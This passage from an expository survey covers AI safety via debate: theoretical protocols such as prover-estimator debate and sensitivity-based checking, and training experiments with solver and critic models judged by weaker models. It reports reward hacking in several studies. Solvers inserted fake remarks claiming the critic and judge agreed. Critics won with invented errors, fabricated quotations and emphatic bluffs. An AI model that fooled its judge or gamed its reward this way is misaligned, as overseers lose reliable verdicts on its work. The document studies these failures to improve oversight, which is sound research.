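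Together, the two guarantees imply that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, provided her arguments are stable and she knows the answers to her subclaims. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy first, the other (Bob) chooses his best reply, and her strategy is the best available given how he will reply. With an error allowance of 1%, for example, she is right more than 95% of the time.

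### Checking a random piece of the argument

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed the error, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but now has to state which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those statements. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if she was right about it; otherwise Bob wins.

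In the paper's example, a claim about social science holds if most published papers support it. Alice lists two thirds of all the papers as support. If at most half really support the claim, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed. Bob picks a listed paper at random, and the chance that it is falsely listed is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. He does not need to know in advance which papers those are. If he draws 17 times, the chance of missing all of them is below 1%.

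If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false paper would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol lets him reject the argument as too sensitive.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of the weights as small as possible, and that sum is ρ. If he then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of finding an error in a false argument is at least 1/ρ. The corrected version of stability in prover-estimator debate is the same quantity.

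With 99 subclaims in each split and three rounds, the numbers are:

| Alice's argument at each split | Errors that overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed and 66 are true | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| A majority is needed and 50 are true | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Exploring every branch would mean checking q^d claims, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, which here is 99³, or 970,299. One run of the protocol catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of runs needed grows with ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and about 300 runs bring the risk of missing it below 1%. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals q and the protocol has no advantage over checking every branch.

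In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning estimates depend on how Alice currently lies. If training changes her strategy, he may have to learn new estimates. In the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning a player can rely on it whatever the other does and however well the other is trained. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins. Bob's sampling rule catches a liar with the same minimum probability however she lies, and he can follow it without having seen her strategy before.

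The guarantee also holds for each individual question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees soundness only on average over many questions, so Alice could still lie successfully on a particular topic. The word "dominant" is slightly too strong, because if Bob knew where the flaw was, he would do better to go straight to it. But the sampling rule works even if he knows nothing about the subclaims, which is his situation when he faces an obfuscated argument.

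### What the opposed rewards contribute

Both protocols keep the players' rewards strictly opposed, as in the 2018 game, but change what a player must do to win. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, the honest player had to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to find an error in the estimates, and in the newer protocol, the prover has to offer an argument that random checks can test.

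Opposed rewards matter more in prover-estimator debate than in the newer protocol. The estimator has to learn good probabilities, and he does so because the prover takes reward from him whenever she can predict his errors. In the newer protocol, Bob does a calculation and then makes a random draw. For a rule as simple as majority vote, the overseer could write a short program to replace him. There would then be no second player to reward, but Alice would still have a reason to be honest, because she would lose when a person found a false subclaim.

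Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. Instead, they use a single prover, which performs a long calculation that relies on many human judgements. If the result would hold even if a small share of those judgements were wrong, the person checking it needs to verify only a few. For a result that tolerates errors in 5% of the judgements, the number of checks is on the order of 20, multiplied by factors that depend on how much certainty the checker wants. Other researchers had already proved that no method of this kind can work for every calculation, because some results depend on every judgement being right.

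This condition is a special case of low sensitivity, which suggests that much of the protection against obfuscation comes from requiring robust arguments. An overseer can require them with or without a competing debater. However, the single-prover method needs a full description of the calculation at the start, whereas Alice can choose her decomposition as the debate goes on.

A lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also limits how much a more cooperative critic could help. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees Alice's whole tree of subclaims and can question her freely, but a reliable checker still needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^d. Rewarding Bob for the judge's success could not reduce this number, because the proof already assumes that he is entirely on the judge's side. It also assumes that the final subclaims are all different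 and that the checker can learn about them only by asking for human judgements. A critic with useful knowledge of its own might do better, but the paper leaves open how a protocol could use such knowledge safely.

### True arguments that the protocols reject

Requiring stability excludes some true claims. In the example of the 99 papers, 50 of them may really support the claim, in which case Alice is right but still loses. Both papers defend this as reasonable caution, because a conclusion that could be overturned by misjudging one of the 99 deserves little trust when people do the judging. That argument is convincing for a review of noisy studies but less so for a proof, where each step may be certain and the conclusion needs all of them.

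Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A protocol can always avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting anything that might be one. Barnes had always seen the problem as how to accept honest arguments that look the same, such as a long proof that a primality test works. Barnes pointed out that stability rules out arguments in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct.

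The revised definition softens this a little by making stability a matter of degree. An argument that needs three subclaims to be true has ρ = 3 and takes fairly little work to check. But with 99 necessary steps, the protocol takes as much work as checking everything, so Barnes's objection still holds for long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and using debate for the rest. That would help with primality tests, but not with the physics questions, where an honest argument can have dozens of steps that nobody has formalised.

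Independent evidence can make an argument more stable, because a claim supported by many separate findings can still hold if a few of them fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a stable argument is always possible with enough independent support. However, someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent. Twenty papers that use the same faulty dataset are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, so those experiments do not show how often a stable argument exists.

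Rejecting sensitive arguments can also reward exaggeration. Suppose that 50 of the 99 papers support a claim and that the protocol allows a sensitivity of at most 4. If Alice truthfully reports 50, she loses immediately. If she reports 66, her argument passes the sensitivity test, and a single random check finds one of the 16 false papers only 24% of the time, so she wins 76% of such debates. Requiring her to pass 17 separate checks cuts her chance of success to below 1%. An overseer who trains on the result of a single check could teach her to inflate her evidence, even though her answer to the original question is correct.

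According to Irving, prover-estimator debate also needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for instance because they are copies of the same model. He was answering a commenter who asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is. If Alice were much stronger, she could exploit errors in Bob's estimates that he could not notice. Sampling does not have this weakness, as long as Bob can work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

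### Whether training would find these strategies

The theorems describe how players would behave at an equilibrium or if they followed a given strategy, but they do not show that training a language model would produce that behaviour. Honesty can earn very little more than lying. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice always wins in the newer protocol, while a liar may win 63 debates out of 64. Training would have to detect that difference amid all the other variation in reward between debates. Checking each answer many times before giving any reward would make the difference larger, but would require many more human judgements.

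For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob, the estimator, several times for every update to Alice, the prover, so that he is close to his best reply whenever she learns. They also suggest monitoring Alice's average reward, because a known threshold separates successful training from failure. This check needs no labels, but it works only if Bob is well trained. Otherwise, Alice could earn a high reward by exploiting his mistakes while giving wrong answers.

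*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when debaters do not know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. The debaters face one question after another and see the judge's verdicts, but never the correct answers. In one example, opposed debaters can keep getting half of their answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

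The result is less damaging to opposed rewards than it sounds. In the example, the debaters know the answers to all but one of the questions. Even on the familiar questions, a proposer that gives the right answer can lose half the time, because it has to guess which argument the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues count a proposer as optimal if its worst-case result is as good as possible, and the familiar questions already make that worst case losing half the time. A proposer that guesses at random on the remaining question forever does no worse, so it also counts as optimal, even though a single verdict would have revealed the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning would penalise each wrong guess and would probably stop the guessing.

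The cooperating debaters aim to make as few mistakes as possible. Lechner and colleagues assume this goal in their model, but rewarding real debaters for accuracy would again require labels.

Lechner and colleagues' more general results show that a judge's errors can cause many more mistakes in debate than wrong labels do in standard online learning. In standard online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, and k wrong labels need cause only about k extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, for some sets of possible judges, debaters who would make at most m mistakes with a perfect judge make a number proportional to k × m when the judge errs k times, even if they cooperate fully. Both zero-sum protocols rely on a person to judge the final subclaim correctly, and their guarantees do not cover a person who keeps making the same kind of error.

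## Google DeepMind's zero-sum training of a solver and a critic

Most early experiments on debate did not train the models on the judge's verdicts, and the results were mixed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they answered alone. Human judges went from 60% to 88%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried nine tasks and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate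 helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. They said that training the debaters still had to be tested. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues did fine-tune a Llama model to win debates that year, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

### The training game

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights stayed fixed. The questions were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each had a known answer, which the researchers used to measure the results but not to reward the debaters.

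On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out questions. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model is grading a stronger one. A game runs as follows:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
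3. The judge reads all the visible text and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver receives r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r.

A player whose output breaks the required format gets −1 in place of its whole reward. As with the penalty for long critiques, this does not increase the opponent's reward.

About half of each training batch trains the solver and the other half the critic. To train the critic, the algorithm takes one solution and samples several critiques of it. To train the solver, it samples several solutions and one critique of each. The baseline has no critic, so the solver receives r. Another run gives the solver a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which provides a rough ceiling on what the judge's votes could achieve.

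The critic exists only to improve the training signal. At deployment, Kenton and colleagues would keep the solver's first answer and discard everything after it.

### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

To find out whether the solver is fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with the known answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

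TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

In an invented example, a solver gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge accepts 630 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61 and the solver's average reward is 0.72. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 690 of the right answers and 270 of the wrong ones. The solver's reward would rise to 0.96 and the MCC would fall to 0.20. A critic that persuaded the judge to reject right answers would also lower the MCC, so the measure detects judge hacking by either player.

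In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily during training. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer. The highest accuracy on held-out questions was:

| Source of the solver's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ground-truth run:

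(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is less certain than the improvement, because the ceiling comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent, even though whether they succeed depends largely on how hard the question is.

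After the peak, accuracy with debate levelled off, while accuracy in the baseline declined. This difference matters more to an overseer than the peak itself, because finding the peak takes labels, and an overseer without them would not know when to stop training the baseline.

The critic may not account for all of this stability. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual value, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how much of the delay a lower learning rate alone would have caused. But slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should stretch out both the rise and the fall in accuracy, whereas accuracy in the debate runs plateaued about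 40% of the way through training and did not fall afterwards.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that opposed players might cycle, forgetting old skills and relearning them. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of one player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic improved for about the first 25% of training and the solver for about the first 40%. After that, neither player consistently beat the other's neighbouring versions, although players caught in a cycle would be expected to.

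### What the solver learned to write

Without a critic, the solver learned to add remarks to its solutions in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, agreeing that its answer was right. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

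One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile. The problem is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. The solver answered 128, but the correct count is 704, because the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. The judge accepted the solution, which also included claims that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would follow the logic, along with a prediction of an easy win.

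With a real critic, the solver did not develop this habit, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. Some critiques were what the designers of debate had hoped for. In one problem, the solver found a minimum by assuming that a sum could reach a certain lower limit. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no positive numbers produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution.

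Tricks that work on a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training questions, the solver rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new questions than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for the solver rewarded by the judge. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect the solver's behaviour on many others.

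### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made the judge unlikely to solve the problems by itself. They also tested a longer game in which the solver replies to the critique before the judge votes. The reply and the original solution earn the same reward.

The weakened judge's MCC held up best in the game with a reply and worst with no critic, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, accuracy was nearly as high as in the shorter debate with the standard judge. The extra turn itself seems to have helped, since the debates with and without a reply both train two players together. In preliminary runs, a reply did not help the standard judge, probably because its verdicts were already holding up.

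Letting the solver reply did not make the players more honest. Without a reply, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote its accusations in capitals. It did much the same when the solver could reply, even though the solver gained votes by exposing false claims. The solver's replies also contained capitals and accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the reply.

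### Instructions that conflict with the reward

The critic's default prompt called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the role. But the reward favoured raising even a weak objection over confirming a correct solution. The critic receives nothing if it confirms a solution and all eight votes go to the solver, but it receives 0.125 if a weak objection wins a single vote.

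Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to point out skipped steps and quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Training produced the same behaviour when Kenton and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for the strongest evidence against the solution.

The quibbles show that averaging the votes rewards the critic for creating a little doubt about a correct answer. They rarely won a majority, so a critic rewarded only for winning the overall verdict would usually have gained nothing from them. But averaging also gives the algorithm a smoother signal and, as Irving and colleagues argued for graded scores, discourages desperate gambles.

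Kenton and colleagues then instructed the players to mislead. The solver's prompt asked for a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the solver obeyed, sometimes mentioning in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt but recovered to about the same peak.

This recovery also happened in the baseline, so it does not depend on opposed rewards. Apparently, it was easier to win votes by solving the problem correctly than by defending a deliberate mistake. Debate still had the higher peak and the more reliable judge.

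Another critic was prompted to mislead by defending wrong answers and attacking correct ones. Early in training, it sometimes conceded to plainly faulty mathematics. With the weakened judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, because the judge accepted many of them and the critic earned reward for them. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

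Training therefore weakened the effect of instructions that lowered a player's reward, but not of a dishonest instruction that raised it. Kenton and colleagues point out that the test was also mild, because the misalignment came from a prompt. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop as readily.

### Other ways of assigning the reward

In one side experiment, the critic's reward depended on whether the judge reached the correct verdict, so the critic had to support correct solutions and expose wrong ones. Only the critic received this reward, because the solver was a separate model whose weights did not change. Like any reward based on truth, it requires labels showing which solutions are correct.

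The critic's reward rose only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it directly for doing so, so lack of ability does not seem to be the reason. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

The reward itself may also have contributed. Suppose the judge would be right about 80% of solutions without help. A critic rewarded for correct verdicts can improve its reward only on the other 20%, where it must change the judge's mind. A critic that receives 1 − r can gain from any solution, correct or not, that the judge would otherwise accept. It has more opportunities to earn reward, but some of them involve misleading the judge.

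The critic had a different task and opponent from those in the main runs, so this was not a direct comparison of opposed and cooperative rewards, and Kenton and colleagues warn against comparing the reward curves. The result does show that rewarding honesty is not enough to make a critic persuasive. If the judge often ignores good explanations, the critic may know the right verdict and still learn little about how to persuade the judge of it.

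Preliminary runs that allowed draws performed about the same as the baseline or worse, as did runs with an outside critic that was not learning alongside the solver. Kovařík's example gave a theoretical reason to count confusion as a draw, since a debater who shares the points equally still has a reason to criticise. Kenton and colleagues do not report the reward for a draw, so their result cannot confirm or refute that argument. The runs with an outside critic suggest that the benefit comes from training the critic against the solver as the solver changes, and not just from showing the judge a critique.

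Another failed variant was itself constant-sum. Instead of adding a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same question and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. They hoped that a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see. The solver learned to hack the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Opposed rewards give a player a reason to expose an opponent's mistakes, but this helps little when the player cannot comment on them, and here neither solution contained a response to the other.

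### Why the critic needed a word limit

The main results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, but a visible critique that exceeded it received a penalty proportional to the excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic came to win on almost every question, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

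The rewards explain this kind of collapse. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, then r is close to 0 for right and wrong answers alike, so the solver has almost nothing to learn from, even though the two rewards still add up to 1. Because the total is constant, the players can't both gain by fooling the judge, but one can still do so at the other's expense.

The order of play makes this more likely. The critic can adapt its argument to the solution, while the solver has to write a solution that will survive a critique it hasn't seen. In the shorter game, the solver also has no chance to expose a bluff. A rival team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that its critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

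Khan and colleagues had limited each argument to 150 words in 2024, also because their judges favoured longer text. In the DeepMind runs, peak accuracy was similar under the three limits. At 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game. Shorter limits did not entirely remove the problem. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in which the critic pointed out real mistakes but also insisted, in capital letters, that the judge had to reject the solution.

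A drawback of the word limit is that some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. A critic that finds one of these may do better to raise a simpler objection, and the judge may accept the wrong answer. The runs do not show how often this happens. Someone also has to choose the limit. Kenton and colleagues could check their choice against known answers, but an overseer without labels would find it harder to tell whether a critic was winning because the solutions were bad or because the judge was easy to fool.

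Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic in principle, comparing it to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible. They consider even lies acceptable if the solver's answers turn out correct and aligned, because users never see the critiques. Accuracy recovered with a misleading critic, which gives this view some support. Still, they call the content of the critiques they got perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work, and one of their main aims for future research is to reduce the critic's judge hacking.

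A dishonest critic could also affect the solver, because the two share the same weights. The model keeps whatever it learned from writing the critic's text, even if that text is discarded at deployment. Kenton and colleagues argue for debate on the grounds that rewarding bad behaviour in training may make a model misbehave more widely, and a critic that bluffs successfully is rewarded for bad behaviour. They did not test whether this affected the solver's honesty elsewhere. Using separate weights for the two roles would reduce this risk and stop the roles from interfering with each other's learning, but it would double the memory needed.

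All of these runs used competition mathematics, where the judge can sometimes catch an error by working out the answer. It can't do this for questions of taste or values, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to resist.

Mathematics was a difficult test in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number. Even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might still have to solve the whole problem. This removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge can settle the question by checking one disputed step.

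## A critic paid only when the proposal is rejected

In Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. The proposer earns reward when the judge accepts its solution, and the critic earns reward when the judge rejects it. The rewards are zero-sum, and assigning them requires no ground-truth labels.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both roles, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the two-turn version, the proposer writes a solution, the critic responds and the judge decides. The four-turn version adds a reply from the proposer and a second response from the critic before the judge decides. For comparison, Wells and colleagues trained one proposer in consultancy and another directly on the correct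 answers. The runs they showed all used a single random seed.

In both versions of debate, the proposer became more accurate on held-out questions than with consultancy, but less accurate than the proposer trained on correct answers. The judge became less reliable. In the four-turn run, its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals.

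The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. For example, it declared proposals insufficient as proofs, although MATH problems require an answer rather than a proof. In the four-turn game, the critic also learned to begin by agreeing that the proposal appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to attack the proposal in its final turn.

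A stronger judge still came to reject more correct proposals, but more gradually. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge, its verdicts were nearly perfect at the start of training, and all the training methods gave similar accuracy.

The gain over consultancy is weaker evidence than the change in the critic. Wells and colleagues relied on one seed and spent more effort refining the prompts for debate than those for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer could already solve most of these problems before training, which they think is why Wells's team limited the proposer's reasoning to 768 tokens. So some of the improvement may have come from the proposer learning to fit solutions it could already find into fewer tokens.

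### How a proposer can learn while losing

The proposer's training depends on whether correct proposals win more often than wrong ones, even if both usually lose. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the average proposer reward from each proposer's reward. Training then made the proposals with above-average rewards more likely. A critic that lowers every proposal's reward by the same amount does not affect this comparison.

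Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a similar algorithm that also divides by the spread of the rewards. Their results depend on one number:

J = chance of accepting a correct answer − chance of accepting a wrong answer

In their model, accuracy rises if J is positive, falls if J is negative and shows no consistent trend if J is zero. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and accuracy changed direction at J = 0 as predicted. When J is positive, errors mainly slow learning. At J = 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

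The following invented example assumes that each proposal has an even chance of being correct.

| Critic | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | J | Correct verdicts | All eight proposals lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.02% |
| Usually wins by bluffing | 12% | 2% | 0.10 | 55% | 56% |
| Always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 100% |

In the middle row, the judge does little better than chance, but a correct proposal is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one. The proposer learns to favor correct proposals, though it learns nothing from more than half of the questions because all eight proposals get the same reward. In the bottom row, it learns nothing from any question. The continued rise in accuracy suggests that Wells and colleagues' critic had not reached that point.

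Rad and colleagues assume that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. If some kinds of wrong answer are especially convincing, a positive J may not be enough, because a model can learn to produce those. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics, with no opposing critic. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20%, so at least 74 of every 100 answers were wrong but accepted.

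A judge that rejects too much therefore does less harm to a proposer's training than one that accepts convincing mistakes. Rejecting too much wastes training data, but it does not necessarily favour wrong answers. The judge's errors matter more if the overseer also wants to use the verdicts, such as to decide whether a particular solution is safe to use.

### The critic's payoff and the last word

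Wells and colleagues trace the spurious critiques to two features of the game. The critic gains nothing by being honest about a correct proposal, and it always speaks last, so the proposer cannot answer its final accusation.

The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, but the reward favoured a successful bluff, much as it did for Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker". Letting the critic agree, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does, would not remove this incentive. Wells and colleagues' critic agreed at first, but only to make its later attack more effective.

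The evidence about turn order is less direct, because the critic spoke last in every debate Wells and colleagues ran. When Kenton and colleagues let the solver speak last, their weakened judge became more reliable, but the critic did not become more honest.

Whether speaking last is an advantage depends on the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers had not deliberately introduced a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. An overseer would need to swap the speaking order and measure the effect with the judge it plans to use.

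### Penalties and simultaneous statements

As one repair, Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The rewards would then depend on more than the verdict, and, as with Kenton and colleagues' penalty for long critiques, their sum would stay constant only if the proposer received what the critic lost. That transfer would give the proposer a reason to call every critique spurious, including sound ones.

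Either way, someone has to rule on the critique, and the penalty works only if the rulings are accurate enough. Suppose that bluffing about a correct proposal raises the critic's chance of winning from 10% to 80%, and that exposing a real error in a wrong proposal raises it from 30% to 90%. If half of all bluffs are penalized, a penalty of k deters bluffing when 0.5k > 0.7, so k must be above 1.4. If 10% of sound critiques are also wrongly penalized, the critic will still make them as long as 0.1k < 0.6, so k must be below 6.

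Any penalty k between 1.4 and 6 therefore works in this example. But if the judge wrongly rules against 45% of sound critiques, k must be below about 1.33 to keep honest criticism worthwhile, which is too low to deter bluffs. Under any penalty high enough to deter them, an honest critic would do better to stay silent, as in Kovařík's example of a flaw that is hard to explain. A judge that can be swayed by emotive language may be unable to make these rulings reliably.

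Wells and colleagues also suggest having both players write their final statements at the same time. This doesn't change the payoff, so the game stays zero-sum. The critic could no longer tailor its last attack to the proposer's last defence, but it could still agree at first and then raise a new objection in its final statement, which the proposer can't answer. A rule against new objections in final statements would address that tactic more directly. Neither change would give the critic a reason to admit that a proposal is correct.

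Word limits, which Kenton and colleagues used, also leave the critic with an incentive to get the proposal rejected. Rewarding the critic for accuracy would remove that incentive but would require labels. Wells and colleagues leave open whether such repairs can produce a robust game or whether each would only expose a subtler problem.

### Checking the objection instead of judging the argument

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, keep the rewards opposed but make bluffing unprofitable. RLAC stands for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, and works as follows:

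1. A generator writes a text or a program.
2. The critic names one specific error, such as a false statement or an input on which the program fails.
3. An external validator checks whether the error is real.
4. If it is, the critic receives 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the generator receives 1 and the critic 0.

The rewards always add up to 1, but the critic cannot win with emphatic language because the validator ignores how the critic argues. For biographies, the validator confirms that the disputed statement appears in the text, to stop the critic from inventing one, and then checks the statement against Wikipedia. For code, it runs both the generator's program and a reference solution on the critic's input and compares the outputs.

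One programming task was to resize a drawing. The generator's program returned a blank canvas of the new size. Before training, the critic proposed a test with a blank canvas, which could not reveal the mistake. After training, it proposed enlarging a canvas that already had a drawing on it.

In eight-sentence biographies written by the model Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed 5.7 times as many validator calls. On code, RLAC raised the average benchmark score of an instruction-tuned model from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the existing tests raised it to 55.9.

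The method depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random labels, a smaller model's share of correct facts fell slightly below its level before training. The validator's labels take less work to produce than a full set of correct answers, because it checks only the claims the critic selects, but they still come from outside the game. For code, they had another model write the reference solutions and kept those that passed the dataset's tests. Open-ended research often has neither a reference solution nor an encyclopedia entry to check against.

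Even with a perfect validator, the reward covers only errors that the critic can find and state as a single check. The generator gets no direct reward for including useful information, so it can avoid objections by writing less. This happened when Wu and colleagues froze the critic and trained only the generator. Wrong facts per biography fell from 12.1 to 3.8, but correct facts also fell, from 19.6 to 17.8. When the critic kept learning, the biographies had slightly more wrong facts (4.8) but also more correct ones (21.6).

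### Whether the critic needs training

If training teaches a critic to bluff, an overseer could train only the proposer. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested how much would be lost by doing this. They imitated training with best-of-N, the method Khan and colleagues had used to make debaters more persuasive, and did not train any models. They generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. To optimise the proposer, they chose the solution that the judge scored highest out of N, and to optimise the critic, they chose the critique that lowered a solution's score the most.

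The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a weaker open-weight model. On ten programming-contest problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a single unoptimised critique lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens did not produce the same gains on these problems, so the benefit did not come only from longer outputs.

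Also optimising the critic made no measurable difference on average. The critic's prompt forbade it to concede, so even the unoptimised critic attacked every solution. This result does not show that a critic free to agree would work as well. Arcadia Alignment also cautions that it had too few samples to detect a small benefit.

The effect varied across the ten problems. On five, the stronger critiques helped because they were more likely to contain a numerical counterexample. On another, even the strongest critiques contained no counterexample, and optimising the critic reduced accuracy.

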